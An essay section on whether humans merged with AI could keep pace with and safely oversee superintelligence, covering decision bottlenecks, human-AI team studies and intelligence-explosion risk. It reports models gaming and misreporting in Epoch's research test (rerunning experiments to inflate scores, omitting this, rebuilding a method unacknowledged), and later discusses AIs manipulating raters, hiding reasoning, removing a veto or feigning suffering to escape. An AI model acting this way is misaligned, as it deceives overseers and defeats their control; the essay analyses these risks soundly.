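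Deciding at a higher level is a good way to reduce waiting, but there is still a limit to how much work one person can direct. Someone who makes a 10-minute decision every 10 minutes for eight hours makes 48 decisions. If each one governs 10 hours of work, they direct 480 hours of work a day, as much as 60 full-time employees could do. A faster AI would finish that work sooner, but would then have no approved work until the next day. To direct more, the person would have to cover more work with each decision or share the decisions with other people.

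The waiting also comes back when the person has very little spare time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human attention as a queue in which tasks wait their turn. If questions arrive at random, and the time they take varies about as much as its average, their formula becomes:

average wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × average time per question

Here ρ is the share of time the person is busy. If questions take 10 minutes to answer, someone who is busy half the time starts on each one after an average wait of 10 minutes. The average wait rises to an hour and a half at 90 per cent busy, and to 16 and a half hours at 99 per cent. To answer promptly, a person has to be idle for a good part of the day.

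Adding people would help most when their projects are separate. People working on one project have to coordinate, and faster agents give them more output to fit together. In an illustration by Liang that uses invented numbers, a project finishes soonest with 100 people if they have no AI, but with 18 if agents make each person ten times as productive. Similarly, a million people could not decide on a country's energy plan a million times faster than one person.

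### Asking only when it matters

An AI could also handle routine choices and leave the important ones to the person. Suppose a person currently makes a decision after every 10 hours of work. If the AI could safely handle 16 of every 17 of those decisions, the person would be needed only once every 170 hours. The person could then keep up with the AI at 1,000 times speed without giving more abstract instructions. This is probably the most practical of the replies, since a good human assistant already works this way.

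The AI must be able to recognise which choices matter. Suppose it faces 10,000 choices, and the person would care about 100 of them. It refers 95 of those to the person, and mistakenly refers 1 per cent of the other 9,900. The person receives 194 questions, about half of them pointless, and spends more than 32 hours answering them. The AI makes the other five choices they would care about without asking them.

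The person could look for such misses by checking a random sample of the cases the AI did not refer to them. But a sample of 100 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of including any of the five. Sampling is a good way to discover mistakes an AI makes often, but a poor way to catch a rare one, however disastrous. Liang's hidden preferences are even harder to catch, because the AI would have to know that the person will care about something they have not yet thought about.

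A heavy workload makes this worse. In the model of Bartolucci and Vivo, each check delays everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, even a diligent reviewer's best policy is to let more of the moderately risky work through unchecked and to spend less time on the rest. Bartolucci and Vivo derive this result mathematically and do not test it on real reviewers, but the human in a hybrid with an ever faster AI would face the same growing queue.

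### A model of the person

A more radical reply would take the slow human out of most decisions. An AI could learn a person's preferences from their past choices and messages, or from brain recordings, as Pugnet proposes. It would then act on its prediction of what the person would say. The delay would almost disappear, and if the predictions were good enough, the person would get what they wanted.

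Even if a system accurately predicted what a person would decide, the decision might not be the person's own. Jiang wants people to confirm the words an implant detects, partly so that they can be answerable for them. An accurate prediction alone does not meet this standard, because the person has not confirmed it.

On this view, the AI makes the decision when it acts on a prediction of what the person would want in a case they have neither approved nor settled by an earlier instruction. If the AI suggests an answer and the person considers and accepts it, the decision is theirs, but it still takes them time. If they have told the AI to renew any contract that costs less than last year, they have decided about all such contracts in advance, and the AI can renew one instantly. But a supplier might offer a lower price because it has moved its factory to a country with forced labour. If the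 person has never considered this, and the AI renews or cancels the contract because it predicts they would want that, the decision is the AI's.

The person could try to cover every case by telling the AI to "do what I would do". This is a real decision to delegate, and they can withdraw it as long as they keep the power to do so. But it settles the forced-labour question no better than "do whatever is best" would. A right to object afterwards helps only if the AI's action can be undone, and making the AI wait 10 minutes for objections before it acts would bring back the original delay.

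Delegating to a good model of oneself could still be sensible. Some people appoint a relative to make medical decisions if they fall unconscious. A relative who knows the patient well may choose what the patient would have chosen, which respects the patient's wishes, but the unconscious patient is not in charge of the treatment.

The model would also go out of date. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed could do as much thinking in a week as a person could in 19 years without sleep. Someone who reviewed the model's choices every Monday would find the results of 19 years of guesses about what they wanted, many about situations that did not exist the Monday before. They could tell the AI to stop and wait for an answer whenever it reached something unfamiliar. They would then be making those decisions themselves again, but each one would take 10 minutes.

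## Do humans still add anything to what AI can do alone?

Waiting 10 minutes for a human decision makes sense only if that decision is better than the one the AI would have made alone. A hybrid can therefore match a superintelligence only if the human improves its decisions, or at least doesn't make them worse. Researchers have compared people, AI and teams of both on many tasks. Chess players were among the first to try such teams.

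### The chess record

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in which each player could consult a computer. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out much of Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

"Freestyle" chess tournaments, which allowed any combination of people and computers, produced the best-known evidence for hybrids. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the 2005 event with three ordinary computers, finishing ahead of the chess supercomputer Hydra and grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good method could beat a strong computer playing alone, and even a strong player with a machine and a worse method.

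Human judgement was still useful at that time because chess programs calculated very well but misjudged some long-term features, such as blocked positions where neither side could make progress. A player who knew these weaknesses could compare several programs and have them search deeper where they disagreed.

But the tournaments do not show how much the people mattered. They had few games, so luck affected the results, and the winning team had several programs and its own preparation as well as two humans. A fair test would have had a team and an automatic system play hundreds of games on the same equipment. Ratings of chess programs do not answer the question either, because they come from games between programs on equal hardware.

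Programs then improved until there was very little left to correct. The standard rating formula gives the weaker side's expected score when the players are d points apart:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

The best human chess players have ratings of about 2,850, and the best programs over 3,500. With a gap of 650 points, the human should score about 2 per cent of the available points against the program. Humans and programs are rated on separate scales, so this figure is rough, but a player who disagrees with one of these programs is nearly always wrong. In correspondence chess, which allows computer help, strong players now draw almost every game, so any remaining human contribution hardly shows in the results.

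Chess had a cyborg period, in which teams of humans and AI beat either one alone. Nobody can say exactly when it ended, but counting from 1998, it probably lasted 10 to 20 years.

### What experiments on teams have found

The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, and compared each human-AI combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

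On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone. The pooled effect was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), measured in Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. An average combination would therefore rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's scores. Combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, so people gained from having the AI even where the AI would have done better without them.

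The results also depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, adding the AI gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, adding people caused a loss of 0.54. Two of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

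Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations lost most clearly on decisions, such as diagnosing a disease or forecasting demand, and did better at creating content. But only about a tenth of the studies involved creation, and their average gain of 0.19 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026), a review of work on human-AI collaboration, therefore overstates the evidence when it treats creation as a clear success.

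These results are a problem for the merger argument, which assumes that a hybrid can always accept the AI's answer and so do no worse than the AI alone. People in the experiments could have accepted the AI's answer, but often did not.

### Why people make a better AI worse

The fake-review team scored 69 per cent but could have done much better. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one partner was right on 88 per cent of the reviews (1 − 0.27 × 0.45), and a team that always knew which partner to believe would have matched that figure.

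In a yes-or-no task, overruling the AI reverses its answer, so it helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases that the person overrules. Suppose people overruled the AI on 20 reviews out of 100 and were right about eight of them. They would correct eight answers and spoil 12, lowering the score from 73 to 69. Improving on a more accurate AI is harder. If the AI were wrong only once in 100 reviews, a person who found that mistake but also reversed two correct answers would lower the score from 99 to 98.

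Tong attributes such losses to misplaced trust. In experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or the algorithm's, and did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. Some people distrust a machine that is better than they are, and others accept its output without question. In a 2021 model by Fügener and colleagues, people who work with an AI can also lose the unique knowledge that was the main reason to have them on the team.

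But Tong is too pessimistic to conclude that people cannot reliably oversee an AI's decisions. People in the bird experiment must have known fairly well when to trust themselves, because the team could not have reached 90 per cent otherwise. Tong proposes that the AI explain itself until both partners understand what each is good at. One tool does this with a debriefing after people and AI agents complete a building task in the video game *Minecraft*. This should help as long as the person can follow the explanation, but a superintelligence might have reasons that nobody can follow.

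Tong also describes a success in psychology. Researchers had a theory of how people choose between options that differ in several ways. They looked for choices that the theory got wrong but that Centaur, an AI trained to predict people's choices in psychological experiments, got right. They used these cases to improve the theory until it predicted as well as Centaur. The researchers gained a theory they could understand, which is valuable, but their predictions were no better than the AI's.

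Tests of newer models show both patterns. In a trial published in 2024, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those without it scored 74. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained little from a model that did better on its own.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two models and gave them eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Participants with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 from the better model. The pilot compared two human-AI teams, so it does not measure what the people added to either model.

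### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

In both the bird and the fake-review experiments, people judged one case after another. A mathematician who spends weeks on one problem with an AI has much more opportunity to contribute. The most famous result of 2026 came from such a partnership.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a known estimate. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with the company's AI, Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge led the search from a simpler setting, where two ideas worked together, to one where they might work together again.

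One of these ideas goes back to an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov about a related problem. To limit how many points can satisfy an equation, Stepanov built a function that equals zero many times over at each of those points, a property called multiplicity. The function's degree limits its total number of zeros, which in turn limits the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, because finding one would require something like differentiating a whole number.

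To get round this, Claude proposed a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift would imitate some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain would have about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this step to astonish other mathematicians, and remembers tens of similar moments. Claude also had technical mastery in an area where Alpöge admits he has little, and "far outpaced" him near the end.

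So Alpöge chose the problem and the general approach, and Claude worked out much of how to carry it out. Choosing the problem was the smallest part of Alpöge's contribution, since every number theorist already wanted to solve it. Knowing which simpler problem to imitate mattered far more.

Alpöge released a computer-checkable proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis before mastering much of the mathematics around it. The proof is about 17 million lines long and came with no paper to explain it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that he ran four separate machine checks with Claude's help, and that they found no errors in any of the proof's 175,187 files. People already know that the result is correct and are now trying to understand it. Rubinstein is writing an explanation for human readers, with three AI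 systems as assistants. The second draft has 265 pages and still relies on the computer proof for its main inequality.

Claude had worked on the same problem in August with much less human help. It did not solve the problem but improved a related result, on the share of the zeta function's zeros that provably lie where Riemann predicted. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself vet its approaches. The people supervising it mostly told it to keep going and believe in itself. Anthropic reports that Claude then offered to write a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check its findings. Alpöge was one of the two mathematicians who examined them.

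Claude produced a by-product when it had no mathematician to steer it, and three months later it produced the proof with Alpöge steering. If the steering amounted to picking one direction out of 650, it supplied only about nine bits of selection in Ashby's sense, but that choice may have been decisive. This is the best recent example of premise 2's prediction that a person can direct an enormous amount of work with a few high-level choices.

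This is still only one example. A newer model may explain part of the difference, and nobody knows whether Claude would have found the same direction in another 650 attempts. Researchers can no longer test this on the Riemann hypothesis, because future models will have learned the proof. Instead, they would have to give the same model several unsolved problems and assign mathematicians to only half of them.

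### Whether AI can invent a training method

AI research matters most for the merger debate, because an AI that can do it alone could start an intelligence explosion without human involvement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to invent something as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

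Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from techniques the model had already learned. Claude Fable 5 made no useful improvement.

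Both models also exaggerated. They reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would look like progress, and their notes show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out, so a person had to check everything the models reported.

Newer models that probably had the paper in their training data still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method, got several bad results and stopped. Coming up with the idea was only one obstacle, since the models also struggled to make a known idea work.

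The models in Epoch's test faced a much higher human standard than the agents that beat human researchers in the study by Chen and colleagues, so the two results may not conflict. The models competed with a successful published method, while the agents competed with ideas that people had developed in a day at most. Most human researchers would probably also fail to invent a method as good as the published one with 3,000 hours of computing time. Epoch's test shows that these models fell short of excellent human work, but not how they compare with a typical researcher.

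*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also compares AI with good human work. Agents spent six days and thousands of dollars of computing on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors, who graded the results, rejected both.

People also remain better at much ordinary work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standards for employees. The two best models averaged 65 per cent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, and none reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

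### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

People and models work together every day inside AI companies. METR assessed one of them, Anthropic, over 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and found that progress had roughly doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. The size of that acceleration is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

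If the estimate of two is right, the researchers themselves have probably sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). The argument has four steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and better algorithms. AI help speeds up only the algorithms, so to double the overall pace, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast.
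2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that progress is proportional to √(labour × compute).
3. With the same compute, going k times as fast then takes k² times as much labour. That means between 4 and 9 times as much.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the figure to perhaps 10.

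Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by 19 per cent. Cotra's figure also depends on the second step. If experiments matter more than labour, researchers would need an even larger speed-up to double the pace.

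By Amdahl's law, a researcher can become 10 times as fast only if at most a tenth of the original work still goes at the old pace. People still seem to be needed for that tenth. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although the model was a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results.

### Cyborg periods field by field

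Most studies compare teams with people alone or with AI alone, but not with both, so several entries in this table are judgements:

| Field | Do teams beat people alone? | Do teams beat AI alone? | Likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, easily | No measurable gain | AI period |
| Spotting fake reviews | Yes, 69% to 55% | No, 69% to 73% | AI period |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Barely, 76% to 74% | No | AI period |
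| Alignment research with an automatic score | Probably | Little sign of it, since starting from human ideas made little difference | Close to the AI period |
| The hardest problems in mathematics | Yes | Probably, on the evidence of the Riemann proof | Cyborg period |
| AI research as a whole | Yes, perhaps 10 times as fast | Yes, since AI cannot yet do all of it | Cyborg period |
| Office work at Epoch | Probably | Probably, since no model meets the employee standard | Cyborg period |

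The fields in the AI period have narrow tasks with clear right answers. People still contribute where someone has to decide what to try next or whether a result is worth having. They can be needed even when there is a clear right answer, as in mathematics. A computer could check every line of the Riemann proof, but it could not show Alpöge and Claude early on whether their approach was promising.

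A field can also be in different stages at once. A doctor may add nothing to an AI's diagnosis from a written case but notice something about a patient that nobody wrote down.

### How long such periods last

The cyborg period in chess lasted 10 to 20 years, but newer ones may be much shorter because AI is improving faster. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. On that timeline, the cyborg period for AI research would last only about two years if it began in late 2025, when progress at Anthropic sped up.

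A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that an AI becomes useful to a team once it can do one-hour tasks and makes the human unnecessary once it can do 1,000-hour tasks, which take a person about half a year. Getting from one to the other takes about 10 doublings in the length of task that AI can complete. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, as in METR's latest measurements, that is three years. The two thresholds are guesses, but even if the second were 1,000 times higher, getting there would take only six years.

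This reasoning assumes that the work stays the same. The goal of chess is fixed, but mathematicians can move to new problems once AI has solved the old ones. Mathematics as a whole could remain in a cyborg period for much longer than any particular kind of problem, as premise 3 predicts. But moving to new problems keeps people useful only if they choose or approach them better than AI does. Alpöge still did in 2026, at least for this problem. The cases in this section do not show that people will keep that advantage, which AI companies are working hard to remove.

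### What an implant might change

Nobody has compared an AI alone with the same AI connected to a healthy person's brain. The results of experiments on human-AI teams may not apply to such a hybrid, for several reasons.

Most participants in these experiments worked with an unfamiliar AI for a short time. Someone with an implant might use the same system for years and learn its weaknesses, as the best freestyle players did with their chess programs.

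The link might also change how people experience the AI's answers. Tong adopts a theory by Litvinova and colleagues that people could come to treat an AI as part of an "extended self". Its answers would then feel like the person's own intuitions, so the person would never have to decide whether to trust an outsider. Musk hopes for much the same from his tertiary layer. But someone who accepted every such intuition on the hotel reviews would score 73 per cent, the same as the AI alone. They would no longer make the result worse, but they would add nothing to it. To do better than the AI, they would have to spot the wrong intuitions, which may be harder when the intuitions feel like their own.

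A more promising design would let software combine the two judgements. An implant might detect a person's doubt before they put it into words, as Jiang suggests for error signals generally. After thousands of cases, the software could learn when this person's doubts tend to be right and ignore them the rest of the time. Such a system should seldom do worse than the AI alone, and would do better for as long as the person noticed anything the AI missed. The drawback is that the AI would control when the person's judgement was used.

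An implant would not give the person knowledge that the AI lacks. In the meta-analysis, adding a person helped when the person was better than the AI at the task and hurt when the AI was better. A superintelligence would be better than people in virtually every domain.

In nearly all of these tests, though, the right answer did not depend on the person taking part. For example, a participant's preferences have no bearing on whether a hotel review is fake. But the right choice of where to live depends partly on what the person choosing wants, and they know things about that which an AI has to infer.

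## Would a hybrid make an intelligence explosion less dangerous?

A person who no longer improves an AI's decisions might still make the AI safer. An intelligence explosion is dangerous mainly because AI systems could become far more capable before anyone noticed that their aims were wrong, and by then people might be unable to correct them. Supporters of merging hope that a human inside the system would slow the AI's self-improvement to a speed people can follow, keep the system's values human, and leave people in power. A hybrid might do one of these without the others. It could improve slowly towards a terrible goal, or serve one person faithfully while everyone else lost power.

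### How much a human would slow the feedback

If an AI could design and train a successor in one week, and each successor were twice as capable as the last, then without human review capability would double 52 times in a year, unless chips or ideas ran out first. If the company's staff had to spend 12 weeks examining each new model before it could start on the next, a generation would take 13 weeks. Capability would then double four times in a year, making the models 16 times as capable. That is still very fast, but the staff would have four chances a year to decide whether to stop, each after 12 weeks of examining the latest model.

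This would be a big improvement by Yudkowsky's standards. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of a fast explosion as one that takes weeks or hours rather than years or decades.

But the slowdown comes from the rule, not from merging, since the staff could examine the models at ordinary desks. If implants let them finish in six weeks, there would be more than seven doublings in a year, and the models would become about 170 times as capable. The hope that merging would slow an explosion therefore conflicts with the hope that a hybrid could keep up with pure AI, because keeping up requires the person to cause hardly any delay.

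Supporters can answer that understanding each model matters more than delay. If reviewers with implants learned as much in six weeks as they used to learn in twelve, they would know the model just as well. That is a fair point about the reviewers, but governments and the public would have half as long to react to each model.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin made a similar case for speed. According to FXStreet (2023), he suggested that implants could shorten the feedback loop between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. People could then take part in each decision and would have less reason to hand high-level planning to the AI. He is probably right that people delegate more when taking part is tedious. But a faster link would not make them think faster, so they could not consider decisions made every few milliseconds.

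### Engelbart and tools that improve tools

A hybrid might also start its own feedback process, in which people with better implants design better implants. Suppose each generation takes five years, with one year for design and four for manufacture, surgery and checking whether patients stay healthy. Designers who worked ten times as fast would shorten this only to 4.1 years, which is slow enough for anyone to follow. The process could go much faster if most improvements were software updates to existing implants. Niplav also raises the possibility that an implant could give people enough access to their own brains to improve them directly.

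Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, discuss a historical case of people trying to improve the tools they used to make tools. Robin Hanson, an economist, introduced the case with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that are useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson was sceptical because bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

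Engelbart came closest to trying this of anyone Hanson knew. He saw early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that pursued the idea for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse seen in public, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. Engelbart never suggested that his team could take over the world, but if good tools for making tools were enough to start an explosion, his team should have been able to start one. Its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed.

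Hanson's explanation is that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which accumulate from a large community of builders and users. Engelbart's ideas did eventually help improve computers, but through an industry and over several decades.

Yudkowsky put more weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. Engelbart's tools sped up the visible part of intellectual work, such as moving text around on a page. People still had to come up with the ideas, which their brains did no faster than before. If a designer overestimates tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 per cent turns out to be 2 per cent.

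The gain also has to lead to further gains. Suppose that each improvement leads to another that is k times its size. If k is less than one, all the improvements together come to

total = first improvement × 1/(1 − k)

At k = 0.2, the total is only 1.25 times the first improvement. An intelligence explosion requires a total with no limit, which happens when k is 1 or more. Engelbart's team seems to have had a k far below 1.

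On both explanations, a hybrid would improve slowly as long as people had to do an essential part of the thinking. Yudkowsky thought this would change if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of that work. The AI in a hybrid is such a tool. AI reportedly writes 80 per cent of Claude's codebase (Walsh, 2026, *AI self-improvement tests the limits of human control*). This figure probably exaggerates AI's share of the work, because typing code was never the hard part. Engelbart could have exaggerated the benefit of replacing the typewriter for the same reason. But AI agents have also begun to propose and test their own training methods. As they take over the thinking that limited Engelbart's team, his case becomes less reassuring.

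### Whether rivals would keep the human

A human slows an explosion only if competitors accept the delay. *Cyborg Periods* predicted that once AI overtakes people in a field, the human contribution becomes "negligible to negative", and a company could then gain by removing the human. Even a short delay compounds. Suppose one company doubles its AI's capability every six months with human approval, and a rival does so every five months without it. After five years, the rival has had 12 doublings to the company's ten, so its AI is four times as capable.

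As long as people improve the results, competition gives companies a reason to keep them involved. But during that period, the need for human help already limits how fast an explosion can go. Once AI no longer needs that help, an explosion could become very fast, and companies come under pressure to remove the people who would slow it down.

Rival companies could agree to keep requiring human approval before they train a more capable model. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of* (McKay, 2026) describes a three-step plan that includes letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies. McKay judges that none of the steps would slow development much by itself. The evaluators could still be very useful, because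 they could check that a company really waits for human approval. They would find it harder to check that whoever gave the approval had understood the model.

Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, objected that limits on AI would require unprecedented government surveillance and coercion. He hoped that fusing people with machines would help humanity keep its grasp on the world. Merging would avoid the need for limits if hybrids could outcompete pure AI indefinitely. If they can't, someone has to stop others from building pure AI, which would require much the same surveillance.

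### Whether a human part keeps the values human

Slowing an explosion gives people time to notice that a system has the wrong goals, but it doesn't give the system the right ones. Supporters of merging often assume that a system with a human in it will have human goals. Niplav complained that nobody had explained how this would work, and tried to explain it by listing what a person with an implant could contribute. The table gives four of these contributions and the main difficulty with each.

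| The person supplies | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | The AI proposes outcomes, the person signals how good each one is, and the AI pursues the best | What people rate highly is not always what they want in the end |
| Approval of the AI's thinking | The person follows its reasoning in real time and flags bad steps | The AI may hide its reasoning or think too fast to follow |
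| Long-term plans | People do the long-term planning and AI handles the short term | Rivals can let AI do both |
| A veto | The person can override anything the AI decides to do | An AI with other goals has a reason to remove the veto |

Ratings are the most direct way to give an AI human values. This would be easier if engineers could find the part of the brain that holds those values, but Niplav doubts that such a part exists, because the brain does not seem to keep people's final goals separate from their plans for reaching them. For example, someone may rate a promotion highly only because they expect it to make them happy. An AI that learned to pursue the promotion might get it for them even if doing so ended every friendship they had.

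A two-way implant makes this worse, because the AI could raise its ratings by changing the person who gives them. Niplav points out that people have some defences against manipulation through speech, since humans have always had to deal with others who wanted to manipulate them. But the brain has had no reason to evolve a defence against tampering with its neurons. An AI that could stimulate the brain might even take control of the person and use them to make more copies of itself.

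Engineers could prevent this takeover by building implants that only read brain activity and cannot alter it, but the AI could still manipulate the person through what they see. Niplav imagines someone using software to inspect the AI's internal workings. If the AI understood both the software and human psychology, it could rearrange those workings to look as though it were suffering from its confinement, and so persuade the person to release it. The same trick would work on someone using a screen, so the risk is not specific to implants, but an implant would not protect anyone from it.

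These difficulties mostly arise with an AI that already has goals of its own. This is why Shulman thought that aligning an AI through an implant requires an AI that is already aligned. A defender can reply that alignment comes in degrees. An AI that wants roughly the right things, and does not resist correction, could learn much from a person who was always connected to it. Niplav also expects implants to help scientists understand the brain, which might help them understand neural networks. After collecting the arguments, niplav raised their estimate of the value of implant research for alignment by a factor of about 1.5. They still thought effort was better spent on other work, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

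Implants would also help everyone else who works on AI. If they made all researchers twice as productive, alignment would advance twice as fast, but so would the capabilities that make alignment urgent. Niplav thinks implants would help on balance only if they increased wisdom as well as intelligence. Many people who build dangerous systems are already very intelligent, so intelligence alone does not stop them. A company with a long lead could give its implants only to alignment researchers, which niplav thinks might help a lot. But the company would have to turn away every other customer, including the AI companies that could pay the most.

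### How a person's values could change after merging

Even if the AI were aligned with a person when they merged, the person's values might later change. Sotala and Yampolskiy call the possible result "cyborg values" in their survey. They also report Bostrom's worrying speculation that add-ons which changed people's values could make those people so much more effective that they would outcompete anyone who refused. The new values could then spread without anyone deciding they were better, because the people who cared most about their old values would refuse the add-ons and lose influence.

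The change could also come through ordinary advice. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that people can absorb an AI's preferences and ways of reasoning into their picture of themselves. Someone with a mild liking for cities might ask an AI where to live. After a year of small suggestions about noise, rent and sleep, they might sincerely prefer a village, and the AI could then faithfully follow their wishes by finding them one. If an AI replaced 1 per cent of a person's remaining original preferences each month, about 30 per cent would be left after ten years.

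Friends, books and marriages also change what people want, and most people would not wish to keep the values they had at 15. For a single person, a change seems bad only if they would have rejected it had they understood how it came about. But friends pull people in different directions, whereas one AI model might advise hundreds of millions of people and push them all the same way. If the model had a slight, unintended bias, humanity could end up with that bias, and few people with different values would be left to object.

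Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring how far a person's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions. This would be useful, but a small difference may mean either that the AI has learned what the person thinks or that the person has learned to think what the AI suggests. A better test would compare the person's decisions with those they made before merging, or with those they make after a month without the AI. The second comparison would work for someone who uses smart glasses, but hardly for someone with Kurzweil's enlarged neocortex, because removing the AI would remove most of that person's mind, and the decisions made by the rest could not represent the whole.

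People can also keep their values but stop applying them. Gutoreva and colleagues use the term "cognitive surrender" for handing judgement to a machine without thinking about it. They cite research showing that people who rely too heavily on automated recommendations become worse at noticing errors. Suppose a reviewer has approved 200 AI-designed models, each with an AI-written summary, and all have worked well. The reviewer will probably read the next summary less carefully. The company's records will show that a human approved each model, even if the reviewer is by then unlikely to reject one.

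Gutoreva and colleagues propose designing the person and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other. The AI would have to justify its suggestions, show how uncertain it was and draw on varied sources, while people kept responsibility for goals and value judgements. Regular practice without the AI could also help, as it does for airline pilots who practise flying by hand. These measures are sensible for work that people could do themselves, but they would help much less with judging a superintelligence's plan, because nobody could practise that unaided.

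### Which people would stay in power

Even if a hybrid avoids all this and goes on doing exactly what its human member wants, everyone else would still have to live with what it does.

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the bioethicist Nick Agar argued that society should prevent radical human enhancement. *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) summarises his argument that people's values depend on what they are, so they have no reason to want experiences and abilities that would turn them into something else. In Agar's view, radically enhanced beings would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's. They would threaten other people's autonomy even if they meant well, because those people would still be ruled by a power they could not understand.

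James Hughes, one of the four writers Agar's book argued against, still rejects this conclusion about enhanced humans and thinks the argument applies much better to superintelligent machines. Eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants have not created a new species with its own interests, and a woman with a brain implant for dementia still votes, pays taxes and loves her family. Enhanced people will arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate and fund, whereas superintelligent machines are arriving all at once and even their makers do not understand them. Hughes therefore wants a cautious "immigration policy" for machine minds, which would give them legal status only as they earned people's trust.

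This is a persuasive defence of brain implants for dementia. It is less persuasive for a person linked to a superintelligence, because that hybrid would contain the kind of mind Hughes wants to keep out. Enhancement would also be hard to keep gradual, because, according to premise 5 of the merger argument, a hybrid gains whatever its AI gains. In an intelligence explosion, a merged person's abilities would therefore grow as suddenly as the machine's. Enhancing themselves gradually would leave people behind, but keeping up would make them the sudden, incomprehensible power that Agar feared.

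Hughes would presumably answer that democracies could decide who merges, and on what terms. But he also argues that billionaires are already behaving like hostile posthumans, with powers of surveillance, political influence and control of information that other people lack. He gives the example of Musk, who spent $44 billion on Twitter. If he is right, the first people to merge with a powerful AI might well be those democracies find hardest to regulate.

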